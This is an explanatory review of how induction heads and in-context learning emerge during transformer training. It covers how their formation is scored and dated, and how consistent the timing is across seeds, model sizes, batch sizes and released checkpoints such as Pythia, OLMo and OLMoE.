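# How consistently induction heads and later stages of in-context learning appear across random seeds and model sizes

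## What induction heads are and how their formation is measured

An induction head is a small part of a transformer language model. When a text repeats something from earlier on, an induction head raises the probability that the repetition will continue. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that these heads form during a short period early in training, when in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, also improves sharply. They called this the phase change. Researchers have since trained many more models with different random starting points, sizes, training texts and designs, and their results help show how far findings from one training run apply to others.

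A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, so lower is better. Training consists of many updates, each of which runs the model on a batch of sequences and adjusts its weights, the model's adjustable numbers, to lower the average loss. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, usually the initial weights and often the order of the data. Training again with only the seed changed is the closest researchers in the field can come to repeating an experiment.

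A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running vector, the residual stream, at every position in the text. A layer usually has several attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head forms a query and compares it with keys at that position and all earlier ones. Better matches get larger attention weights, and the weights sum to one. The head then uses these weights to mix information from those positions and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The other main part of a layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately.

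### The two-head circuit

In the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token, the model has to predict that C comes next. Two attention heads in different layers can do this together.

The earlier of the two heads is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies information about that token into the residual stream. The vector at C then encodes both C and the token before it, B. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at the last position from the current token, B. Its keys contain what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at C matches the query and most of the attention goes to C. The induction head's output then raises the logit of C, the raw score from which the model computes C's probability.

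A single layer cannot normally do this. Olsson and colleagues explain that a head computes an attention score from the two positions it compares, and the position of C has no information about which token came before it unless an earlier head has put it there. The rule also works for any A, B and C because it does not depend on a stored table of which words tend to follow which.

A second mechanism can produce the same behaviour. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) calls the version above K-composition, because the first head's output enters the second head's keys, and contrasts it with Q-composition. In Q-composition, the first head is a duplicate-token head, which attends from the second B to the first B and records the first B's position. The induction head uses that position in its query to attend to the next token, C. Both versions end with attention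 on C, so they can't be distinguished by measuring attention alone.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens matter because on ordinary text a head might attend to a likely next word from general word associations. They add that real heads show both properties to varying degrees, though a clear subset shows them far more than expected by chance. Any count of induction heads therefore depends on the chosen cut-off.

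### The scores

The prefix-matching score turns the first property into a number. The researcher draws *n* random tokens, writes them out twice, and averages the attention that a head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. In the form that Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use, the score of a head *h* is

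$$\text{PS}(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\alpha_h(i,\;i-n+1)$$

where α(*i*, *j*) is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*. For A B C A B C, *n* is 3 and the sum takes in the weights from position 4 to 2, from 5 to 3 and from 6 to 4. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.7.

Research groups calculate the score differently. Aoyama and colleagues use *n* = 50, the default in a common software library, while Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 tokens four times and average over ten such sequences. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, use the same sum as the formula above but divide by *n* − 1, which hardly matters because it raises every score by only about 2 percent at *n* = 50. Chance matters more when the context, the stretch of text the model can use at once, is very short. With only four tokens to attend to, a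 head that spreads its attention evenly already puts 0.25 on the right one. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that, to be better than chance at the 1 percent level, a score had to reach 0.72 for a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 for 8 and 0.16 for 16.

Other scores apply the same idea on a different scale. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) divides the attention on the target token by a baseline for the other positions, and counts a head as an induction head when this selectivity exceeds 50. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) uses a small artificial task with labelled examples, and subtracts the attention on the wrong label from the attention on the right one. A score of 0.5 on this scale is not equivalent to a prefix-matching score of 0.5.

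All of these measure only where attention goes. Logit attribution measures how much a head's output, sent directly to the model's final step, raises the logit of the correct next token relative to the other tokens in the sequence. Recall accuracy is the share of positions in the second copy where the whole model ranks the correct token first.

The in-context learning score needs no repeated sequence and no choice of head. Olsson and colleagues compute it on ordinary text as

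$$\text{ICL}=L_{500}-L_{50}$$

where *L*₅₀₀ and *L*₅₀ are the average losses at the 500th and the 50th token. If the loss is 3.4 at the 50th token and 3.0 at the 500th, the score is −0.4, and a more negative score means that the model gains more from the longer context. (They sometimes state it with the sign reversed.) They call the two positions somewhat arbitrary. The 500th stands near the end of a 512-token context, and by the 50th the text has already revealed such things as its language and type of document. They also report that other positions lead to the same conclusions.

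The score is a difference between two losses, so it can stay flat while both fall. A constant score late in training therefore does not prove that the model has stopped changing internally. The score also differs from what many people mean by in-context learning, which is accuracy on a task that the prompt demonstrates with a few examples. A model can improve on one measure without improving on the other.

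The scores do not always change at the same time. In one run of a model with 125 million weights, Aoyama and colleagues saw prefix matching, logit attribution and the average rank of the correct token change abruptly at about the same time, and recall accuracy slightly later. Recall accuracy lags because it counts only cases where the model ranks the correct token first, so it stays at zero even when the correct token moves from last of 50,257 ranks to second.

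### Dating an abrupt change

Measuring a score throughout training gives a curve, and saying when induction heads emerge requires choosing a single point on it. Suppose a run produces the following invented prefix-matching scores.

| Updates | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

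The simplest method dates emergence to the first checkpoint at which the score exceeds a fixed threshold. Aoyama and Wilcox use this method, and so does Xu. On the invented curve, a threshold of 0.2 puts emergence at 400 updates, and 0.5 puts it at 600.

Another method looks for the steepest slope. The curve climbs fastest between 400 and 600 updates, by 0.15 per hundred, so the midpoint of the climb, 500, is the natural date. The work that researchers usually cite for this method in fact does something else. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, who studied attention to grammatical structure in a different kind of language model, choose the point where the slope increases the most:

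$$\text{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\;[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

Here *f* is the score and Δ is a fixed distance between measurements. This is the point where the score's growth accelerates most. With Δ = 100, it is at 300 updates, because the score gains 0.07 in the 100 updates before it and 0.12 in the 100 after.

Aoyama and colleagues fit three joined straight lines to the curve, for the slow start, the climb and the plateau, and take the first knot, where the first two lines meet. In the best fit to the invented numbers, this knot is at about 265 updates.

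Different methods applied to the same curve date formation at 265, 300, 400, 500 and 600 updates. All of these dates are valid, because the methods mark different points on the climb. The knot and the point of greatest acceleration mark its start, the steepest slope marks its middle, and a threshold marks whatever height the researcher picked. A twofold difference between two published dates may therefore come entirely from the method.

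The methods also fail in different ways. Suppose a second run has a curve of the same shape but half the height, so that it levels off at 0.40. The knot, the acceleration and the steepest slope occur at the same updates as before, but the 0.2 threshold now gives 600 updates instead of 400, and the run never crosses 0.5. Aoyama and colleagues found such lower final scores in runs with larger batches.

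Noise, by contrast, can move the point of greatest acceleration without changing either threshold date. For example, if a bad measurement lowered the value at 800 updates from 0.74 to 0.64, the point of greatest acceleration would move from 300 to 800 updates, while both threshold dates would stay the same. Aoyama and Wilcox chose the threshold for this reason.

The available checkpoints limit how precisely any method can date the formation of induction heads. OLMoE, an openly released model that Xu examined, has no public checkpoint before 20 billion tokens of training, and its induction heads already pass the cut-off there. They could therefore have formed at any point up to 20 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues identify a window of training rather than a single point, and they select it from the rate of change of the in-context learning score.

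### The choice of clock

The invented curve plots training progress in updates. Researchers also measure training in tokens or as a share of the whole run. The number of tokens equals the number of updates times the number of sequences per batch times the length of each sequence.

Suppose two training runs use sequences of 1,000 tokens, one with batches of 16 sequences and the other with batches of 64, and induction heads emerge in both after 1,000 updates. The timing is identical when measured in updates, but by then the first run has processed 16 million tokens and the second 64 million. If each run lasts 1.6 billion tokens, induction heads emerge 1 percent of the way through the first and 4 percent of the way through the second.

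Measuring training in updates instead of tokens can reverse a conclusion about when induction heads form. When Aoyama and colleagues made the batch smaller, induction heads emerged after more updates but fewer tokens.

Share of training has its own problem, since it depends on when the developers decided to stop. Xu dates induction heads to 23 billion tokens in OLMo 1B, another open model, and to 20 billion in OLMoE. Those dates are close, but they are about 0.8 and 0.4 percent of training, because OLMo 1B trained for about 3 trillion tokens and OLMoE for over 5 trillion. The planned length of a run can affect an early event only through settings that depend on it, such as a learning rate (the size of each update's changes) that rises over the first 1 percent of the run.

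The choice of training-progress measure makes no difference in some model collections. The Pythia models, a public suite with many early checkpoints, all trained on the same number of tokens with the same batch size and sequence length, so two models at the same point by one measure are at the same point by the others. This simplifies comparisons within the suite, but agreement among its model sizes can't show which measure induction head formation follows.

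### Four things that "consistent" can mean

In the weakest sense, induction head formation is consistent if, in every run, some head comes to score well above chance and in-context learning improves abruptly. Even this test depends on a cut-off, and a run may show only one of the two changes.

A second possibility is that the stages keep their order. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, followed seven Pythia models through eight checkpoints. In all seven, induction heads appeared at around update 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shown in a prompt's examples, appeared at around update 16,000. That gap is so wide that no sensible dating method would reverse the order. Prefix matching and recall accuracy rise almost together, so a different threshold could reverse theirs.

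Agreement in timing is harder to establish, because every run must use the same measure of training time, the same score and the same method for deciding when the heads formed. It also requires an estimate of how much timing varies between seeds, and few groups train enough copies of a model to make one. A difference of 200 updates between two model sizes means little if two seeds of the same size differ by as much.

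In the strictest sense, consistency means that the same heads perform induction. Xu compared the heads that passed the induction cut-off when the circuit formed with those that passed it at the end of training. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was about a third in each of three models. Induction persisted within single training runs even though other heads replaced many of those that had performed it.

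The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary because a transformer's architecture treats them all the same, so induction heads can have different numbers in two seeds without this being evidence of inconsistency. Researchers can instead compare which layers contain induction heads, how many there are, and how much the model's predictions worsen without them.

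## The 2022 survey of thirty-four models, each trained once

Olsson and colleagues based their account of the phase change on 34 transformers, which they followed from early in training to the end. They reported that every model with more than one layer goes through the change early and in about the same stretch of training, and that models of all sizes gain about the same amount from context. Later studies have mostly tested, narrowed or corrected these claims. The models varied in size, design and training text, but the survey included only one run of each.

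### The models

Twelve of the models are small ones that the group trained for the survey. Six have only attention layers and six also have MLPs, with one to six layers in each series. All have 12 heads per layer and a context of 8,192 tokens. Each was trained for 10,000 updates, or about 10 billion tokens, with a checkpoint saved every 50 updates. Attention-only models are unusual, but they are easier to analyze. Without MLPs, a model's output is close to a simple sum of the heads' contributions, so researchers can tell what each head did.

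The full-scale series consists of six models with MLPs, the largest of which has a thousand times as many weights as the smallest. Anthropic, the AI company where the group worked, also used these models for other projects.

| Layers | Weights, not counting embeddings | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 million | 8 | 32 |
| 6 | 42 million | 12 | 72 |
| 10 | 200 million | 20 | 200 |
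| 16 | 810 million | 32 | 512 |
| 24 | 2.7 billion | 48 | 1,152 |
| 40 | 13 billion | 40 | 1,600 |

A modified-key series has one- and two-layer models, each with an unmodified control. In the modified models, a head's key at one position can blend in the key from the previous position, so a single layer can perform induction. The group also trained the small models again on a different dataset, bringing the total to 34 models.

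The small models learned from a mixture of filtered web pages, internet books and several smaller sources. About a tenth of the mixture was Python code. The full-scale models used an improved version of roughly the same mixture. The second dataset for the small models contained only internet books.

### What changed during the window

Before the phase change, the models' loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower than at the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A nat is the unit of loss measured with natural logarithms. At a gap of 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token, compared with about 1.16 times at 0.15 nats. Olsson and colleagues report that over 75 percent of the final gap formed during the phase change.

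The survey also checked that the jump does not depend on the two chosen positions, by plotting how fast the loss falls as the context grows at every position and snapshot. Early in training, the loss mostly stops improving around the 50th token, but after the phase change it keeps improving well past that point.

Induction heads form while the in-context learning score is changing. The prefix-matching scores of some heads, which had been low, climb abruptly in this window. The loss curve also has a small bump there, the only stretch of training where the decline in loss speeds up instead of slowing.

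The last sign comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of long lists of numbers differs most. For each snapshot, the group recorded the loss on 10,000 tokens, each from a different piece of text, to get one list of 10,000 numbers. Plotted along their two main directions, the lists from a training run form a path that bends sharply during the phase change. The plot leaves out movement in other directions, but it shows that the model's predictions as a whole, not just its gain from context, start changing in a different way at that point.

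Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. The in-context learning score was bound to jump inside the window because the group used it to set the window's edges. The group didn't use the loss bump or the bend in the PCA path to set the edges, but both come from losses on the same fixed set of text as the score. Only the prefix-matching score is a different kind of measurement, computed from attention patterns on random tokens. The survey therefore shows one broad change in the models' losses and a change in attention that happens at the same time.

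The group uses a passage from a Harry Potter novel only to illustrate how the phase change affects individual predictions. During the change, the model gets much better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys", a name that appears several times in the passage. It gets worse at predicting "Potter" where "Mrs Potter" first appears, because "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" both times before and the model now predicts that the pattern will continue. An induction head would produce both effects.

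One-layer models never form induction heads and gain little from a longer context. Their loss curves have no bump, and their PCA paths have no bend. Among the small models, the loss of the deeper models first separates from that of the one-layer model at the bump. The one-layer models had the same training text and schedule as the other small models, so neither of those is enough to cause the phase change.

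### Two dates for one event

Olsson and colleagues place the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is about 1 to 2 percent of training for the large models. For the small models, which trained on only 10 billion tokens, the same window would run from a quarter of the way through training to halfway. But in describing how they trained the small models, they put the phase change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. The two ranges overlap only from 2.5 to 3 billion tokens.

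Later authors have repeated both ranges. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, give 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues cite 1 to 3 billion, and contrast it with the 64 million to 2 billion that Aoyama and Wilcox had found in their own models. Comparisons of new results with the 2022 window therefore depend on which range they use.

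The choice of range also matters for a possible confound, the training schedule. The 2022 group looked for scheduled changes in the training settings that might have set off the phase change, and concluded that none lined up with it. In the small models, the learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the weight decay, a constant pull of the weights toward zero, dropped at update 4,750, after about 5 billion tokens. The learning rate stops rising in the middle of the phase change if the earlier range is used, and the weight decay drops at its very end if the later one is used. The one-layer control shows that the schedule can't cause the phase change by itself, but the schedule could still affect when it happens. Since all the small models had the same schedule, any such effect would have shifted them together, and their phase changes would still have happened at about the same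 time.

The survey also kept batch size and context length nearly constant, and Aoyama and colleagues later found that these two settings determine when induction heads form. All the models had a context of 8,192 tokens and processed about a million tokens per update, except that the 24- and 40-layer models moved to larger updates after 2.15 billion tokens. The survey could therefore show that model size makes little difference to the timing, but it could not identify the settings that matter most.

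### Changing the text and removing heads

Training the small models on books tested whether the phase change depends on one particular mixture of text. It developed in the same way, in models with and without MLPs. A mixture that includes code and web pages has a lot of exact repetition, so it matters that the phase change also appeared with books alone. But this comparison covers only two datasets, both of natural text, and the survey did not measure how much repetition either contained.

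The survey's strongest evidence that induction heads perform in-context learning comes from ablation, which means removing part of a trained model and measuring the effect. The group ran a snapshot once and saved the attention pattern of every head. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the other heads forced to use their saved patterns. Removing the head could therefore change what later heads copied but not where they attended. They did this more than 50,000 times, across the heads and snapshots of the small models.

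In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. A model's predictions shifted overall between the start and the end of the phase change, and removing an induction head moved them in the opposite direction, as if partly undoing the phase change.

The method is biased because it keeps the saved attention patterns in place. An induction head still attends to the right token even when the previous-token head it relies on has been removed, so the test attributes to the induction head an effect that the two heads produce together.

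Oddly, removing most of the other heads made the in-context learning score stronger. The group's explanation is that the model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the context. If removing heads weakens the general knowledge, the context can contribute more, so the score gets stronger even though the model as a whole gets worse.

The evidence weakens as the models grow. In models with MLPs, removing a head can disturb a later MLP that relied on it, so the drop in performance no longer measures the head's own contribution. If two heads do the same job, removing only one can also have little effect because the other still does it. The group ran no ablations on the full-scale models because they would have taken too much compute. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each removal takes more compute, so they estimate that the total grows as the number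 of weights to the power 1.33. A thousandfold increase in weights would require about ten thousand times as much compute.

Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational for large models.

### What one run per model leaves open

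The survey provides some evidence about seeds even though each model was trained only once. Models with different numbers of layers can't start from the same full set of weights, so the 34 runs cover many different starting points. Every model that could form induction heads in the ordinary way did so, which is good evidence that forming them does not require a lucky initialization.

One run of each size isn't enough to separate the effects of size and seed on when a model changes. The fact that models of all sizes change within the same window is only weak evidence that both effects are small, because the window ends at twice as many tokens as it begins. Two runs could differ twofold in timing and both fall inside it.

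Within each dataset, all models trained on the same examples in the same order, which could also explain why their induction heads formed at similar times. If an unusually repetitive batch of documents came up after 2 billion tokens and helped the heads form, every model would have reached it at the same point, and the dates would have agreed for a reason unrelated to transformers in general. The runs on books make it less likely that the event depends on such an accident, but they too shared a single order. Barez and colleagues note more generally that some runs differ substantially from others with a different seed, so a forecast from one run is uncertain.

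Some of the models also had peculiarities that the group could not explain. In the second half of training, the six-layer attention-only model developed a head that is not an induction head, yet removing it had much the same effect as reversing the phase change. In the four-layer model with MLPs, the effects of ablation were spread far more evenly over the heads than in any other model. The six-layer model with MLPs had a spike in its loss, and removing one of its induction heads changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others. Each of these could be a property of that size of model or an accident of that one run, and a second run with a new seed would have been the obvious way to tell.

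The location of induction heads did vary with model size and design. In the attention-only models, they formed in the last layer. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, more of them formed in the second-to-last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most were in the first half of the network. So although the event recurs at every size, its location does not scale in a simple way, and finding induction heads in the last layer of a small model does not imply that they will be there in a large one.

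Two outside researchers added short comments to the 2022 publication, which are the closest it comes to repeated runs. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that induction heads appeared reliably in his group's own two-layer attention-only models, often with one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second. To test how well the simple description of each head fits, his group replaced the head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the loss caused by removing the head this recovered. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 percent for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65 percent, and matching on two preceding tokens instead of one added another 10 percentage points, so the head evidently does more than its definition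 requires. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in the finished GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, two publicly available families, mostly from the middle layers onward. The comments support the claim that induction heads form in models that other people trained, but neither reports when the heads appeared.

### Too few snapshots of the large models

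The small models had a snapshot every 50 updates, or about every 50 million tokens, which gives about 50 snapshots in the window between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The full-scale models had 14 or 15 snapshots in all of training, at update numbers that double each time. The snapshot at update 2,048 came after 2.15 billion tokens, before the window opens. In the four smaller full-scale models, the next two came after about 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls within the window. In the 24- and 40-layer models, whose updates had become larger by then, the next snapshot came later than 4.3 billion tokens.

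With only 15 snapshots of a large model, two changes a billion tokens apart could appear to happen together. The survey can show that the model formed induction heads between two snapshots and that its in-context learning improved over the same interval, but not which change came first or how close together they were. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a coincidence in time is weaker evidence with so few snapshots.

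### A shared cause

Even where the timing is well measured, induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning may appear together because they share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the phase change may be when the model first learns to combine its layers, as induction requires. Any other mechanism that needs heads in different layers to work together would then form at the same time as induction heads, and some of the improvement in in-context learning could come from those other mechanisms.

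The difficulty grows with model size. A six-layer model in the small series has 72 heads and the 40-layer model has 1,600, so the larger one has room for many combinations of heads that the smaller one could not fit. Above some size, these combinations might together contribute more to the phase change than induction heads do, even though every curve in the survey looked the same. The group regards this as the most compelling alternative to its own account. It argues that a change of mechanism should have shown up in the measurements, which look alike from the smallest models to the largest. That argument depends on how well the measurements can tell the mechanisms apart, and the ablations, which could do so best, exist only for small models.

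### A constant score with changing mechanisms

The most surprising result in the survey is that the score is nearly the same, about 0.4 nats, for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion weights. The group also tried other definitions of the score, measuring the gain from various positions to the last token of the 8,192-token context. The differences between models remained small, and under some definitions the small models gained slightly more than the large ones.

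Large models are nonetheless better at predicting tokens at every position. Most of their advantage arises within the first ten tokens of the text, and after that models of all sizes lower their loss by a similar amount. As an invented example, suppose that a small model has a loss of 4.0 at the 50th token and 3.6 at the 500th, and a large model has 3.0 and 2.6. Both score −0.4, but the large model started from a much lower loss and had already made the easy improvements, such as learning which word commonly follows another. The group thinks that 0.4 nats is probably harder to gain for a large model, but could not explain why the greater difficulty and the greater ability balance so closely.

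The same reasoning applies within a single training run. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling after the phase change, so the loss at the 500th must also keep falling for the gap to stay at 0.4 nats, and the model may need new mechanisms to achieve that. Olsson and colleagues therefore think the case that induction heads account for most in-context learning is stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

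## Induction heads in the released checkpoints of larger models

Few groups can afford to train a model with a billion weights, so most research on how induction heads form at that scale uses released checkpoints. Developers began saving checkpoints at very different points in training.

The Pythia suite has the earliest checkpoints. Each model has 154, taken at initialization, after updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then after every thousandth update up to 143,000. An update covers about 2.1 million tokens, so update 512 comes at 1.07 billion tokens and the next two checkpoints come at 2.1 and 4.2 billion. Induction heads in these models form during this stretch, so two Pythia sizes could form them at token counts that differ by almost a factor of two and still appear to change together.

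The released checkpoints of other model families start later in training. Aoyama and Wilcox left out Bloom because its checkpoints probably all come after the phase change. The earliest OLMo 1B checkpoint that Xu examined is at 2 billion tokens, and the earliest OLMoE checkpoint is at 20 billion. Aoyama and colleagues put the first OLMo checkpoint at 4 billion tokens and thought it was also probably too late to capture the phase change.

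### Agreement across the Pythia sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested Pythia models on four simple tasks at different points in training. In one task, the model should complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In another, it should give a plausible end year for a war that began in a given year. They tested models with up to 12 billion weights and searched for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion. A circuit here is the smallest set of heads, MLPs and connections that keeps at least 80 percent of the model's performance when everything outside it receives input from a misleading version of the prompt.

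In most model sizes, the induction heads in these circuits emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to choose a later year followed immediately. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence about John and Mary, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Each curve is scaled to the model's own range over training, so the curves show when a behaviour grew but not whether larger models have more of it.

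Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned the task with the two names fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the pace of the 160-million model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often the training text requires them. Because all Pythia models trained on the same data, this would lead models of every size to learn a given skill at the same point in training. But all of them also used the same batch size and sequence length, which would have the same effect if those settings determine when models learn a skill.

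The runs by Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that the settings do matter. Using one threshold throughout, they found that induction heads formed after about 2 billion tokens in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, but after about 64 million, a thirtieth as many, in a two-layer model that they trained with only four sequences per batch. In their small models, changing the batch size alone changed when the heads formed. Those models also had different training text and fewer layers than Pythia, so batch size may not account for the whole gap. The 2022 models processed about a million tokens per update and Pythia processed 2.1 million, so the two suites may agree on when induction heads form partly because their batch sizes were similar.

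They mainly asked why a language model's predictions match human reading times best at a certain point in training and less well afterwards. Earlier work had put this peak at about 2 billion tokens, which suggested that the amount of training text determined it. In the small models, the peak shifted with the time at which induction heads formed on three of four reading-time datasets.

They also found that, in Pythia, heads that link words to their grammatical parents appeared at around 512 million tokens, before the induction heads. In the small model, both changes happened between 16 and 64 million tokens, so their order is less clear.

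Aoyama and Wilcox also trained a two-layer model with a penalty on induction-head attention to repeated random sequences. The model's best prefix-matching score stayed near zero for 10 billion tokens, and the model gained less from context than one without the penalty. This adds to the 2022 ablations, which removed heads from models that already relied on them, by showing that a model penalized throughout training did not develop a full substitute.

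### Three models of about a billion weights

Xu's study, a single-author preprint from June 2026, covers one training run each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through 8 of 64 alternative MLPs, so it uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights per token.

Xu tested every head on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contains a random pair A B somewhere among random filler and ends with A, and the question is how much attention the head pays from the last A to B. The exact formula for Xu's selectivity score is

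$$\text{sel}(h)=\frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and *k* the number of target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 1, a perfect head scores 255, and the cut-off of 50 is equivalent to about 20 percent of the head's attention. Some of the ratios Xu reports are higher than 255, however, including one of 585 for attention to the first token. The calculation therefore probably used the head's actual attention to the other positions as its baseline. In that case the cut-off is equivalent to about 16 percent.

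The cut-off comes from a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), which found that removing every head above 50 from Pythia 410M reduced its accuracy on the test sequences to zero. In the three larger models, removing the heads above the cut-off produced 94, 95 and 100 percent of the largest effect that any cut-off gave. But these models rarely complete the sequences correctly even with all heads in place. Their accuracy was 4.05 percent for Pythia 1B, 1.00 percent for OLMo 1B and 4.80 percent for OLMoE, so the check on OLMo 1B rests on about 20 correct answers.

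| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest checkpoint examined | 2.1 million tokens | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| End of training | 300 billion | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |
| At least three heads above the cut-off | about 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| At least half of all heads are attention sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

Xu concludes that induction circuits form within about 0.3 to 2 percent of training. Measured in tokens, however, induction heads seem to form three to four times later in OLMo and OLMoE than in Pythia 1B. Even in Pythia 1B they seem to form late compared with the 2 billion tokens that other groups report for smaller Pythia models.

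OLMoE's date is only an upper limit, because five heads already pass the cut-off at its first checkpoint. Pythia's date reflects the spacing of the checkpoints, since Xu's main comparison includes none between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens. In a separate check of the noise in the scores, the most selective head already scores 125 at update 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). At least one induction head had therefore formed by then, in line with the other Pythia studies.

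For OLMo 1B, the date depends mostly on the requirement that three heads pass. Xu's figures on how early the final circuit appears show one of its three heads passing at 2 billion tokens, the first checkpoint, and a second at 10 billion, but elsewhere in the paper Xu dates the first head to 10 billion. If the 2 billion figure is right, OLMo's first induction head may have formed no later than Pythia's. This would fit the formula that Aoyama and colleagues derived from batch size and context length, which predicts a date before OLMo's first checkpoint.

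That leaves little for the corpus to explain. Xu compares Pythia and OLMo as if they differed in training text but not in architecture. Pythia trained on a mixed collection called the Pile, and Xu lists OLMo as trained on the filtered web corpus DCLM. But the two models also differ in architectural details, and OLMo has twice as many heads per layer. OLMo seems to have added induction heads more slowly after the first, and the training text could be the reason, but these three runs can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

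The preprint's list of checkpoints gives 8.4 million tokens for Pythia's update 8 and 67 million for update 64, but at 2.1 million tokens per update, the counts would be about 17 and 134 million. Xu describes ten checkpoints per model, but the list has nine for Pythia, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE. The wrong token counts are all for checkpoints well before any induction head formed, so they do not affect the estimates of when the heads formed.

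Xu also looked for an earlier sign that a head is about to specialize. The participation ratio measures in how many directions a head's output varies across the 2,000 sequences. Xu takes the singular values σ of the matrix of outputs, which give the amount of variation along each direction, turns their squares into shares *p* that sum to one, and computes

$$\text{PR}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

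The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 10 if it is spread evenly over ten. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, the ratio jumped from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, while the head's selectivity for induction was still below 1. Xu reports a twelvefold lead in tokens, from 0.54 to 6.3 billion. But some head had already passed the cut-off at 2.1 billion, so if it was this one, the lead was at most about fourfold. A high ratio also does not identify an induction head, since heads with other functions have high ratios too.

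### The order of changes in the models' predictions

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared only the probabilities that models gave to words in ordinary sentences, rather than attention heads, across 1,418 combinations of model, seed and checkpoint. These included Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, with ten seeds for each of the smaller sizes, and models of the GPT-2 design trained on a different corpus, OpenWebText. The group also trained 18 models, six seeds each of a transformer and of two designs without standard attention, Mamba and RWKV.

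A regression predicted a model's log-probability for each word from three things: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words in the training text (its 5-gram probability), and how similar its meaning is to that of the context. In every model, the weight of word frequency first rose sharply, then fell as the weight of the 5-gram probability rose, and finally both levelled off. The curves from different seeds were nearly identical.

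The timing of the phases varied much more than their order. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models entered them later. Timing was no more consistent across models when measured in tokens than in updates. The models trained on OpenWebText saw a quarter as many tokens per update as Pythia, yet they generally entered the phases after fewer updates.

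None of this measures induction, because a 5-gram probability comes from the training corpus, while an induction head uses a repetition in the model's input. Michaelov and colleagues cite other work in which heads that use such repetitions appear only after a model has learned the word statistics of its training text. The phases they describe may therefore come before induction heads form, but they did not check whether the heads form at the same point in the sequence of phases in each model.

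### Attention sinks

Xu also tracked attention sinks, heads that put much of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Xu counts a head as a sink when its attention to the first position is at least 30 times the baseline. Sinks became far more common than induction heads. By the end of training, they made up 58 percent of all heads in Pythia 1B, 81 percent in OLMo 1B and 76 percent in OLMoE.

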